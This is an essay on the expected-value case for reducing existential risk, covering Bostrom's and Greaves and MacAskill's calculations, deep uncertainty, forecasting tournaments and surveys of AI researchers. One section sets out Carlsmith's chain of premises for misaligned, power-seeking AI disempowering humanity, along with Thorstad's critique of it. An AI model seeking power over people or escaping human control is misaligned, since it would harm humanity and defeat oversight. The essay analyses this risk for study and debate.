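# Small probabilities, enormous stakes and deep uncertainty in the case for reducing existential risk

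## The calculation and the charge against it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, very large asteroids and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. In an early paper, *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers on a grid by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover. Existential risks are global and terminal, whereas a stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinner ozone layer is global and endurable. Most models count only extinction, partly because a surviving but ruined future is much harder to value.

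Over the past two decades, several philosophers have argued that reducing existential risk, even very slightly, may do more good than anything else people could do with their money or their working lives. Their argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. In outline, the argument makes the same calculation with human lives in place of pounds and the whole human future as the prize.

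It is the best-known argument for longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects on the far future. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define longtermism more weakly, as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the demanding version, on which impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. Here, the far future means the time more than 1,000 years from now, unless an author sets another boundary. Greaves and MacAskill set theirs at about a hundred years.

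The view rests on the premises that the future could hold a vast number of people and that a person's wellbeing counts the same whenever that person lives. The first premise has little force without the second. If population and wellbeing stayed constant for ever, and we discounted future wellbeing by 1 per cent a year simply for being later, everything after the next hundred years would make up only a little over a third of the discounted total. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill accept that such a discount would defeat their argument at the outset, but they reject it, as most moral philosophers do.

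### From a thought experiment to a price per life

Bostrom gave the calculation its best-known form in a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He supposed that a billion people live on Earth at any one time and that this continues for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life (a 1 followed by eighteen zeros), or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that somebody lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million:

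10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

A change in probability far too small to observe yields an expected gain of a hundred million lives. Bostrom called the scenario conservative because it leaves out space settlement and conscious software.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the reduction in this example has to be absolute, taking a risk of, say, 10 per cent down to 9.999999 per cent. A relative cut of one part in a hundred million of the same 10 per cent risk would save only a tenth as many lives. The reduction must also apply to cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the whole billion years, which makes it a far larger achievement than it looks.

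Greaves and MacAskill add a budget to Bostrom's example and compare the result with a charity whose effects have been measured. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life from malaria for around $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives in the near future. For the other side of the comparison, they use three estimates of the expected number of future lives. Their main estimate is 10²⁴. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, results from a one-in-a-billion credence that humanity settles the Solar System and no credence in digital minds or travel to other stars. For their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, they assume humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives a century.

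Asteroid detection is Greaves and MacAskill's most solid case. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which began in 1996, had cost $71 million and tracked nearly all the asteroids large enough to threaten extinction. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, puts the chance that an object at least 10 km across hits the Earth in a given century at about 1 in 1.5 million. Greaves and MacAskill follow Newberry in assuming that such an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. Multiplying these three numbers gives a reduction in extinction risk of about 3 in ten billion. With 10¹⁸ future lives at stake, that is about 330 million expected lives saved for $71 million. The estimate is best known by the figure Thorstad quotes, fourteen cents per life, but the inputs in the June 2021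 working paper give about twenty.

For artificial intelligence, Greaves and MacAskill start from expert opinion, which they say tends to put the probability of existential catastrophe between 1 and 10 per cent. They cite a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 per cent. For their own calculation they use a deliberately low 0.1 per cent for the coming century, and estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1 per cent of that risk. One per cent of 0.1 per cent is 0.001 per cent, or 1 in 100,000, which they offer as a lower bound on what the spending would achieve.

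Their estimates for these and two further cases, in expected lives saved per $100, come out as follows.

| Use of the money | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early asteroid survey | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
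| Bednets (near-future lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the first two columns, every row beats bednets. In the last column, which takes the most cautious view of the future, the early asteroid survey still beats them by a factor of two, but it can't be funded again. Of the remaining options, further asteroid detection falls far behind bednets, pandemic preparedness falls slightly behind, and only AI work stays ahead. On this view, the whole case therefore depends on the row with the least evidence. Greaves and MacAskill themselves write that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety.

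### The calculation as a product

All of these examples have the same form:

gain in expected value = Δp × q × V

Here Δp is how much an action changes the probability of catastrophe, q is the chance that the difference lasts, and V is the value of the future the action protects. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill split Δp further into the probability of catastrophe and the share of that probability that the action removes.

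Few authors state q explicitly. In Bostrom's example it equals 1, because he assumes a cut in risk that covers the whole billion years. Greaves and MacAskill include it in V. Their 10²⁴ is an average over long and short futures, so it should already allow for the possibility that humanity survives one danger and dies of the next. Multiplying their number by a separate q therefore risks counting the same doubt twice. Giving q its own symbol is still useful, because a reader who sees only "10²⁴ expected lives" cannot tell how much continuing danger the estimate allows for.

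The sceptical blog post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* gives the common version of the calculation, which has just two factors, the reduction in risk per unit of cost and the expected value of the future. It illustrates this with a result of about 3 × 10³⁹ lives per dollar. The author once accepted the conclusion but now suspects that people believe such results partly out of deference to authority, and that few have checked the factors against empirical evidence or a detailed model.

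This worry is serious because the errors multiply. If each of the three factors could be a hundred times too high or too low, their product could be a million times too high or too low. V could also be negative. In valuing survival, Greaves and MacAskill assume that future people will on average have lives of significantly positive wellbeing. If average wellbeing were negative instead, lowering the risk of extinction would be a loss.

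### Three probabilities that people confuse

Disputes about the calculation often go astray because the two sides mean different things by "the probability".

They may mean the probability of a catastrophe. Many who work on the subject put this at several per cent or more this century, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at about one in six. These estimates may be badly wrong, but they are not tiny.

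The probability that one particular act or grant prevents a catastrophe can be tiny. Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound is 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion of spending. If the effect is proportional to the money spent, $10,000 buys a 1-in-10-billion chance. Thornley writes in *Summary*, a short guide to their paper, that it can look fanatical to spend $1 billion on a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting disaster when the same money would almost certainly help many people. The problem of fanaticism is whether tiny probabilities should carry that much weight, and it would arise even if everyone agreed on the numbers.

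Another probability, that the future is enormous, is part of V. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a credence of just 0.01 per cent in a Milky Way full of biological humans adds at least 10³² to the expected number of future people, which far outweighs anything that could happen on Earth. The post *strong longtermism is simply correct* calls it useless to argue over the size of the future, because even a credence of one in 10¹⁶ that there will be 10⁵⁶ people yields 10⁴⁰ expected people.

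Critics and defenders of the argument can mean different probabilities. Suppose a critic objects that the argument rests entirely on a minute probability, meaning the chance that humanity will build galactic civilisations. A defender replies that the risk of catastrophe this century is not minute and is closer to the odds in Russian roulette. The reply is true to Ord's estimate but doesn't answer the objection. It may even help the critic, because a species that faces such odds century after century is less likely to reach the enormous future that makes V so large. A critic can make the opposite mistake and infer that the danger itself is remote because one donor has little influence over it.

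### Deep uncertainty

How small a probability is and how uncertain people are about it are separate questions. Economists have worked with a distinction of this kind for a century. Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost of business. An entrepreneur judging whether an untried venture will succeed has no similar cases to count. John Maynard Keynes, whose *A Treatise on Probability* came out the same year, held that some probabilities have no numerical value and that people cannot always say which of two is greater. In a 1937 article he wrote that "we simply do not know" about such matters as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty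 years' time.

The term "deep uncertainty" comes from policy analysis. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation gave it its standard meaning in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model describes the system, what probabilities to put into that model, or how to value the outcomes. The case for reducing existential risk involves all three problems. Models differ on whether the danger will fade or persist. Nobody has data on how often spending a billion dollars averts an AI catastrophe. People who agree about every fact may still disagree on whether it is good to add happy lives to the world.

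A low probability is different from an unknown one. A ticket in a fair draw with ten million tickets has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning, and there is nothing more to learn about that chance. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, described the reverse situation in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in a proportion you don't know. You win a prize if you draw a ball of the colour you named. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to name. But no single set of probabilities fits that pattern. Preferring the first urn for a bet on red implies that the chance of drawing red from the second is less than one half. Preferring it for a bet on black implies the same about black, but the two probabilities must add up to one.

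The chance of drawing red from the second urn is not low on any natural view, but there is no reason to settle on a particular number. The AI estimate of 1 in 100,000 combines the two difficulties. It is small, like the lottery ticket's chance of winning, and there is little evidence for it, as with any estimate for the second urn. Resolving one difficulty does not resolve the other. For example, someone who buys lottery tickets at good odds may still refuse a ticket when nobody will say how many the organisers have sold.

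Some philosophers conclude that a person facing the second urn should have an imprecise credence in red, which is a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. The set might run from 0 to 1, or from 0.3 to 0.7 for somebody with a little background information. With the narrower range, a bet that pays £100 on red has an expected value anywhere from £30 to £70. On the usual rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. The second urn's bet is therefore neither better nor worse than the first urn's, which is worth £50. The two bets are not equally good either, because adding a pound to one would not make it better than the other.

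The same rule can be applied to the AI estimate, assuming 10¹⁴ future lives. Suppose the probability of catastrophe ranges from 0.001 per cent to 5 per cent, and the share of that risk that $1 billion averts ranges from 0.001 per cent to 1 per cent. At the lowest values, $100 saves 0.001 lives in expectation, a twenty-fifth of what bednets achieve. At the highest, it saves 5,000. For someone whose credences span both ranges, the rule does not settle whether to fund AI safety or bednets. Whether it can favour AI safety depends on whether the lowest pair of values should be included. Greaves and MacAskill discuss that pair and say that no reasonable set of credences includes it, though this is less clear to them than the claim that nobody should adopt it as a single best estimate.

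### The precise Bayesian's answer

A precise Bayesian holds that a rational person has one probability for each proposition and revises it as evidence comes in. On this view, deep uncertainty needs no special treatment, because a single probability distribution can represent all of it. The second urn could contain any number of red balls from 0 to 100, which gives 101 possibilities. If a person considers these equally likely, the average chance of drawing red is one half, the same as for the first urn, so the two urns are equally good for a single bet.

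A Bayesian can also represent the difference in evidence between the two urns. If someone draws a red ball from each urn and puts it back, the chance of red on the next draw is still one half for the first urn but rises to about two thirds for the second, because make-ups with many red balls have become more likely. A single distribution can therefore record both a probability and how firmly a person holds it, which answers the complaint that a single number must hide ignorance.

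Greaves and MacAskill apply the method to the long-run future. They accept that we cannot know what it will be like, but reply that ignorance alone is no objection to calculating expected values, since the calculation is designed for uncertain outcomes. When the possible outcomes differ hugely in size, the largest can dominate the average. Suppose one had assumed ten billion people a century for a million years. A 50 per cent credence that there will be no future people at all would only halve the expected number, while a 1 per cent credence in a trillion people a century for a hundred million years would multiply it by a hundred. Becoming less sure about the size of the future, and so giving more credence to both smaller and larger numbers, will therefore often raise the estimate.

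They also reply that uncertainty is a reason for a different kind of longtermist spending. If no project now looks better than bednets, but research might well find one that is, then funding the research could be the best option. A society could also save the money in a fund that pays out when a good opportunity to benefit the far future appears. In their view, someone who appeals to ignorance to defeat the argument would have to be nearly certain that no worthwhile opportunity exists now or ever will. The reply has weight, but it assumes that the research can make progress on these questions and that later governments or donors will act on the findings.

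The Bayesian answer is weakest in justifying its choice of distribution. Ellsberg tells us what the urn could contain, and the symmetry between red and black gives us a reason to treat them alike. We have no similar basis for assigning probabilities to the share of AI catastrophes that a billion dollars would avert. Greaves and MacAskill say they have some sympathy with the complaint that their inputs are arbitrary. They reply that inputs low enough to defeat the argument would be unreasonable, but grant that others will contest this.

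The asteroid estimates show that such choices can greatly change the result even where the science is good. Greaves and MacAskill, like Newberry, consider spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining large asteroids, can set the future at 10¹⁴ lives, and take from Ord a risk of 1 in 150 million for the next century. Newberry treats that number as the chance of extinction and gets just under $1,800 per life, less than half the price for bednets. Greaves and MacAskill treat it as the chance of a collision and apply the 1 per cent and the one-twentieth as before, so their inputs imply about $3.6 million per life, some nine hundred times the price for bednets. Newberry calls the one-twentieth a placeholder and notes that nobody has ever averted an impact.

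Thorstad objects that leading models leave out some of the most important parameters. Leaving out a parameter amounts to assuming a value for it. For example, an analyst who estimates the benefit of preventing pandemics without mentioning other existential risks has assumed that those risks are zero. The published analyses vary some of their inputs, and Greaves and MacAskill helpfully show results for three sizes of future. But for each intervention they use only one figure for the danger and one for how much spending reduces it.

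The charge against the calculation can now be put as an argument:

1. The conclusion that reducing existential risk does far more good than the best ways of helping people now depends on Δp, q and V, and the evidence does not settle these quantities.
2. The analyses that support the conclusion give these quantities single values, either openly or by leaving them out of the model.
3. Representing the uncertainty properly would change the verdict, either by reversing it or by leaving no verdict at all. Greaves and MacAskill deny this premise: they think the verdict survives any reasonable spread of credences.
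4. Therefore the analyses do not establish the conclusion.

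## Where estimates of catastrophe come from and how reliable they are

An action cannot remove more risk than there is, so Δp depends first on how likely a catastrophe would be without the action. Researchers have the best evidence about the smallest risks, such as asteroid impacts. They have no comparable evidence for engineered pandemics and AI, which account for most of the risk in the higher estimates, so they rely far more on judgement for these.

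### What humanity's survival shows

Humanity's age is itself evidence about natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. They assume that natural causes carried the same small risk of extinction in every one of those years. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

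e^(−μt)

At a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 87,000, a species has about a one-in-ten chance of lasting 200,000 years, as *Homo sapiens* has. At 1 in 14,000, the chance is less than one in a million. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" therefore concludes that the true risk from natural causes is probably below the first figure and almost certainly below the second. Over a century, these limits are about 0.1 per cent and 0.7 per cent. Using the survival record of the whole genus *Homo*, which goes back some two million years, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century.

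Because the method needs no list of dangers, it covers natural ones that nobody has identified. However, it is open to survivorship bias. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, all scientists will find a long past behind them, however dangerous their world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long that development takes. In the simplest, where the decisive step can come at any time, correcting for the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly and would have a short past. The limits fail only if an early start was almost impossible. The researchers find that implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

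We can learn very little from the record about dangers that people have created. When applied to the eighty or so years since the first nuclear weapons, the same formula rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 3 per cent, at the one-in-ten level. A risk that high would make extinction almost certain within a century or two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a rough calculation based on John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only a supposition, but the calculation shows how easily human-made risks could exceed natural ones.

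### When the calculation itself may be wrong

For a few dangers, scientists can calculate a probability from theory and observation. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, for example, and can extend the pattern to asteroids large enough to threaten everyone. Such calculations often produce very low numbers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn against taking them at face value, because a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability we need is

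P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose a report's estimate of the chance of some disaster is one in a billion. We think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster. The possibility that the report is sound adds just under one in a billion to the overall probability of disaster, and the possibility that it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

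It is fair to assume a one-in-a-thousand chance that a scientific paper is seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A paper can be wrong in its underlying theory, in the model that applies the theory or in the arithmetic. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. They understood the physics, but the bomb yielded 15 megatons because their model left out the contribution of one kind of lithium.

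Particle colliders are their main example. Some people feared that high-energy collisions could create a black hole, or a hypothetical "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. The argument took about thirty steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere, which is far higher than two in a billion. The safety argument did turn out to have a flaw. It had not accounted for the fact that nobody would survive to observe the destruction of their own planet. The physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was under one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so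 a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the risk was underestimated.

For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable level of harm. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument was flawed and disaster followed had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no good reason to believe it was that low and wanted further study before the latest safety report was treated as final.

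They did praise that report's layered arguments. Physicists expect any black hole from the collider to evaporate at once. If one did not, it would still have to lose its electric charge to be dangerous, and stable black holes probably could not do that. If they could, cosmic rays should already have made black holes that would have destroyed certain dense stars, but astronomers can still see those stars. Each later argument matters only if the earlier ones fail, so together they leave much less room for error than any one alone.

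The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed proof that a machine is safe does not make the machine dangerous, and someone who puts this probability at one in a billion can ignore the correction for possible flaws. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what the number should be, and the formula does not help them estimate it.

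Doubt about an argument moves the estimate towards whatever we would believe without it, because P(X) is a weighted average of the probability if the argument is sound and the probability if it is flawed. This almost always raises a one-in-a-billion estimate and lowers a very high one. If an argument implies a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, but has a 40 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would otherwise be 5 per cent, the result is 56 per cent. Distrust of a model usually favours a higher estimate when the model's own estimate is tiny, although people who distrust models of catastrophe often assume that it favours a lower one.

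### Estimates from chains of premises

Nobody can model AI catastrophe the way astronomers model asteroid impacts. The closest substitute is to break the danger into steps and give each a probability. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this approach to estimate the risk that power-seeking AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have occurred.

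| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity is fully disempowered | 40% |
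| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5 per cent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The main benefit of this method is that critics can identify exactly which step they think is wrong.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the third and fourth. The usual defence of both is that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. Defenders of the argument would have to show that AI systems are likely to want power so much that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.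 He finds that neither the informal arguments nor a leading mathematical one shows this. He also points out that a language model, when he asked, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. That is weak evidence, because a system's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does when it can act.

A reader persuaded by Thorstad might halve both probabilities, which would cut Carlsmith's estimate from 5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. The estimate would not fall to zero, because the premise could still be true even if, as Thorstad concludes, the arguments don't establish it, and because the disaster could also happen in ways the chain leaves out.

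Using a single number for each step hides how unsure people are about that number. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, lets the inputs vary over several orders of magnitude and arrives at a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent. He prefers to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent. Someone could agree with that and still have a much higher estimate. They might have a 70 per cent credence that the risk is 1 per cent and a 30 per cent credence that it is 30 per cent. Their overall probability of catastrophe would then be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 30, or 9.7 per cent, and an expected value calculation needs this average.

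### What experts and forecasters expect

Most well-known estimates are the judgements of informed people. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the following hundred years at 1 in 6. AI was the largest risk, at 1 in 10, followed by engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000. Ord warned that any of these estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

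The most careful attempt to collect such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people who had predicted events over a year or two with unusual accuracy. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and finally debated members of the other group, revising their forecasts as they went. The organisers paid for persuasive written reasons. They also rewarded participants for accurately predicting other people's forecasts, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction.

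The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results of a forecasting tournament in which a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
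| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Ord's estimates should be somewhat higher than the superforecasters' because they cover permanent ruin as well as extinction. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. But Ord and the superforecasters also rank the dangers differently. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction.

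Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views, despite rewards for persuasion. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially when no result would soon prove them wrong. Participants who were most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The setting may also have contributed, as one participant complained that slow comment threads were a poor way to work through such complex questions.

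Neither group was a random sample. About 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously. Roughly half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, though that skill may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

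Surveys of AI researchers also produce estimates of several per cent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, was 5 per cent. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025 and found that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea about power that Thorstad criticises. Many respondents evidently form a view without studying the main arguments, so even a large survey may not reflect informed judgement.

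These estimates are still not small. Airlines would ground any aircraft with a chance of crashing as high as the superforecasters' 1 per cent.

### How the question changes the answer

People handle very small probabilities badly, and their answers can vary enormously with how a question is asked. When the tournament's organisers asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5 per cent. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample some familiar odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, before asking for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million.

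The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which had the greater effect. Asking for percentages may lead people to think in whole numbers from 1 to 99, and a list with several remote odds may suggest that extinction is similarly unlikely. Neither answer reliably shows what those people believe. Another American survey, by the research group Rethink Priorities, found that the most common answer for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1 per cent, while the median was around 15 per cent.

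Asking people about a remote danger may inflate their estimates of its probability. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, by the tournament's organisers, notes that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. This is a problem for any survey of existential risk, because a survey has to ask people about the danger to measure what they believe.

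How a question is asked probably affects specialists less than the public, but it still affects them. Grace and colleagues put differently worded questions to different groups of researchers. The median estimate for AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 per cent. When the question counted only cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. These medians differ by a factor of two, while the public's differed by a factor of several hundred thousand. However, nobody ran the odds experiment on the tournament's participants.

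### What a forecasting record can tell us

The tournament also asked about nearer events, so its participants are beginning to have a track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that resolved first. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

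Both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Across four measures of progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts had put it at 8.6 per cent.

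These misses matter for the extinction forecasts because the superforecasters' low estimates came partly from expecting slow progress. When the organisers asked them to suppose that human-level or transformative AI arrives by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose more than fourfold, to about 1 per cent. They made their last revisions in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and later events are a reason to raise their estimate.

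Across all the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk, so the results don't vindicate the pessimists. A forecaster who is right about mathematics contests can still be wrong about extinction. More questions will resolve in 2030 and add a little more evidence.

Older research suggests that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's organisers, scored political experts over two decades and found that their accuracy fell close to chance by about five years out. The decline varies by subject. In a 2023 paper, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists outperformed generalists in predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not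 in predicting changes to national borders. Both subjects change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast than most. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked for forecasts of ten years or more that could be scored properly. Few old forecasts had clear wording and a stated probability, and he concluded that little is known about how accurate such forecasts can be.

Accurate forecasts over ten or twenty years would give us some reason to trust forecasters' estimates of risk this century, particularly if they had correctly predicted steps on the way to a catastrophe, such as new weapons or AI capabilities. They would give us very little reason to trust estimates for later centuries, which will have technologies and governments nobody has yet seen. Small disagreements about the risk per century also compound over time. At a risk of 1 per cent a century, humanity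 has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, compared with 54 per cent at a risk of 6 per cent.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can defend a probability with similar past events, a trusted theory or a personal record of success. Narayanan and Kapoor say that there are no similar events for this risk and no such theory. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which some people have used as comparisons, don't show whether humans could lose control of a superintelligent machine. That leaves guesswork, and the guesses vary widely. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12 per cent or more, while a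 quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

A good forecasting record would not show that someone's estimates of rare dangers are reliable, because exaggerating those dangers barely worsens a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring rules. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who differs only in never going below 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that the first would score better, we would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. By the same formula, exposing someone who never went below 10 per cent would take around ten thousand forecasts under the first rule. The test would also have to use events other than existential catastrophes, such as elections, and skill at predicting those may not extend to AI.

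They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They argue, less convincingly, that forecasters who are unsure have an incentive to report the upper end of their range, because scoring rules can penalize underestimates so heavily. But as they concede in a footnote, the standard rules reward reporting the average of the range, which is what an expected value calculation needs.

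Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is political. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, and that a stranger's hunch isn't one. They want governments to choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. A reader commenting on their essay points out that uncertainty also weakens their own position. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

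*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that the whole field has neglected methods that other risk analysts use, chosen arbitrary categories of danger and let a narrow set of values shape its definitions. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, for example, covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a fair, sustainable society that lasts a billion years without major technological progress. A probability of "existential catastrophe" therefore combines a forecast with an opinion about which futures are worth having, and most of humanity may not share that opinion. Ord's 1 in 6 is more open to this complaint than the tournament's estimates, which are defined by numbers of deaths.

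Some critics want researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of the far future, and to involve the public in decisions about risk. They also point to frameworks that examine societies' vulnerabilities as well as the hazards they face. These changes would make the estimates clearer and perhaps fairer, but would not supply data on events that have never happened.

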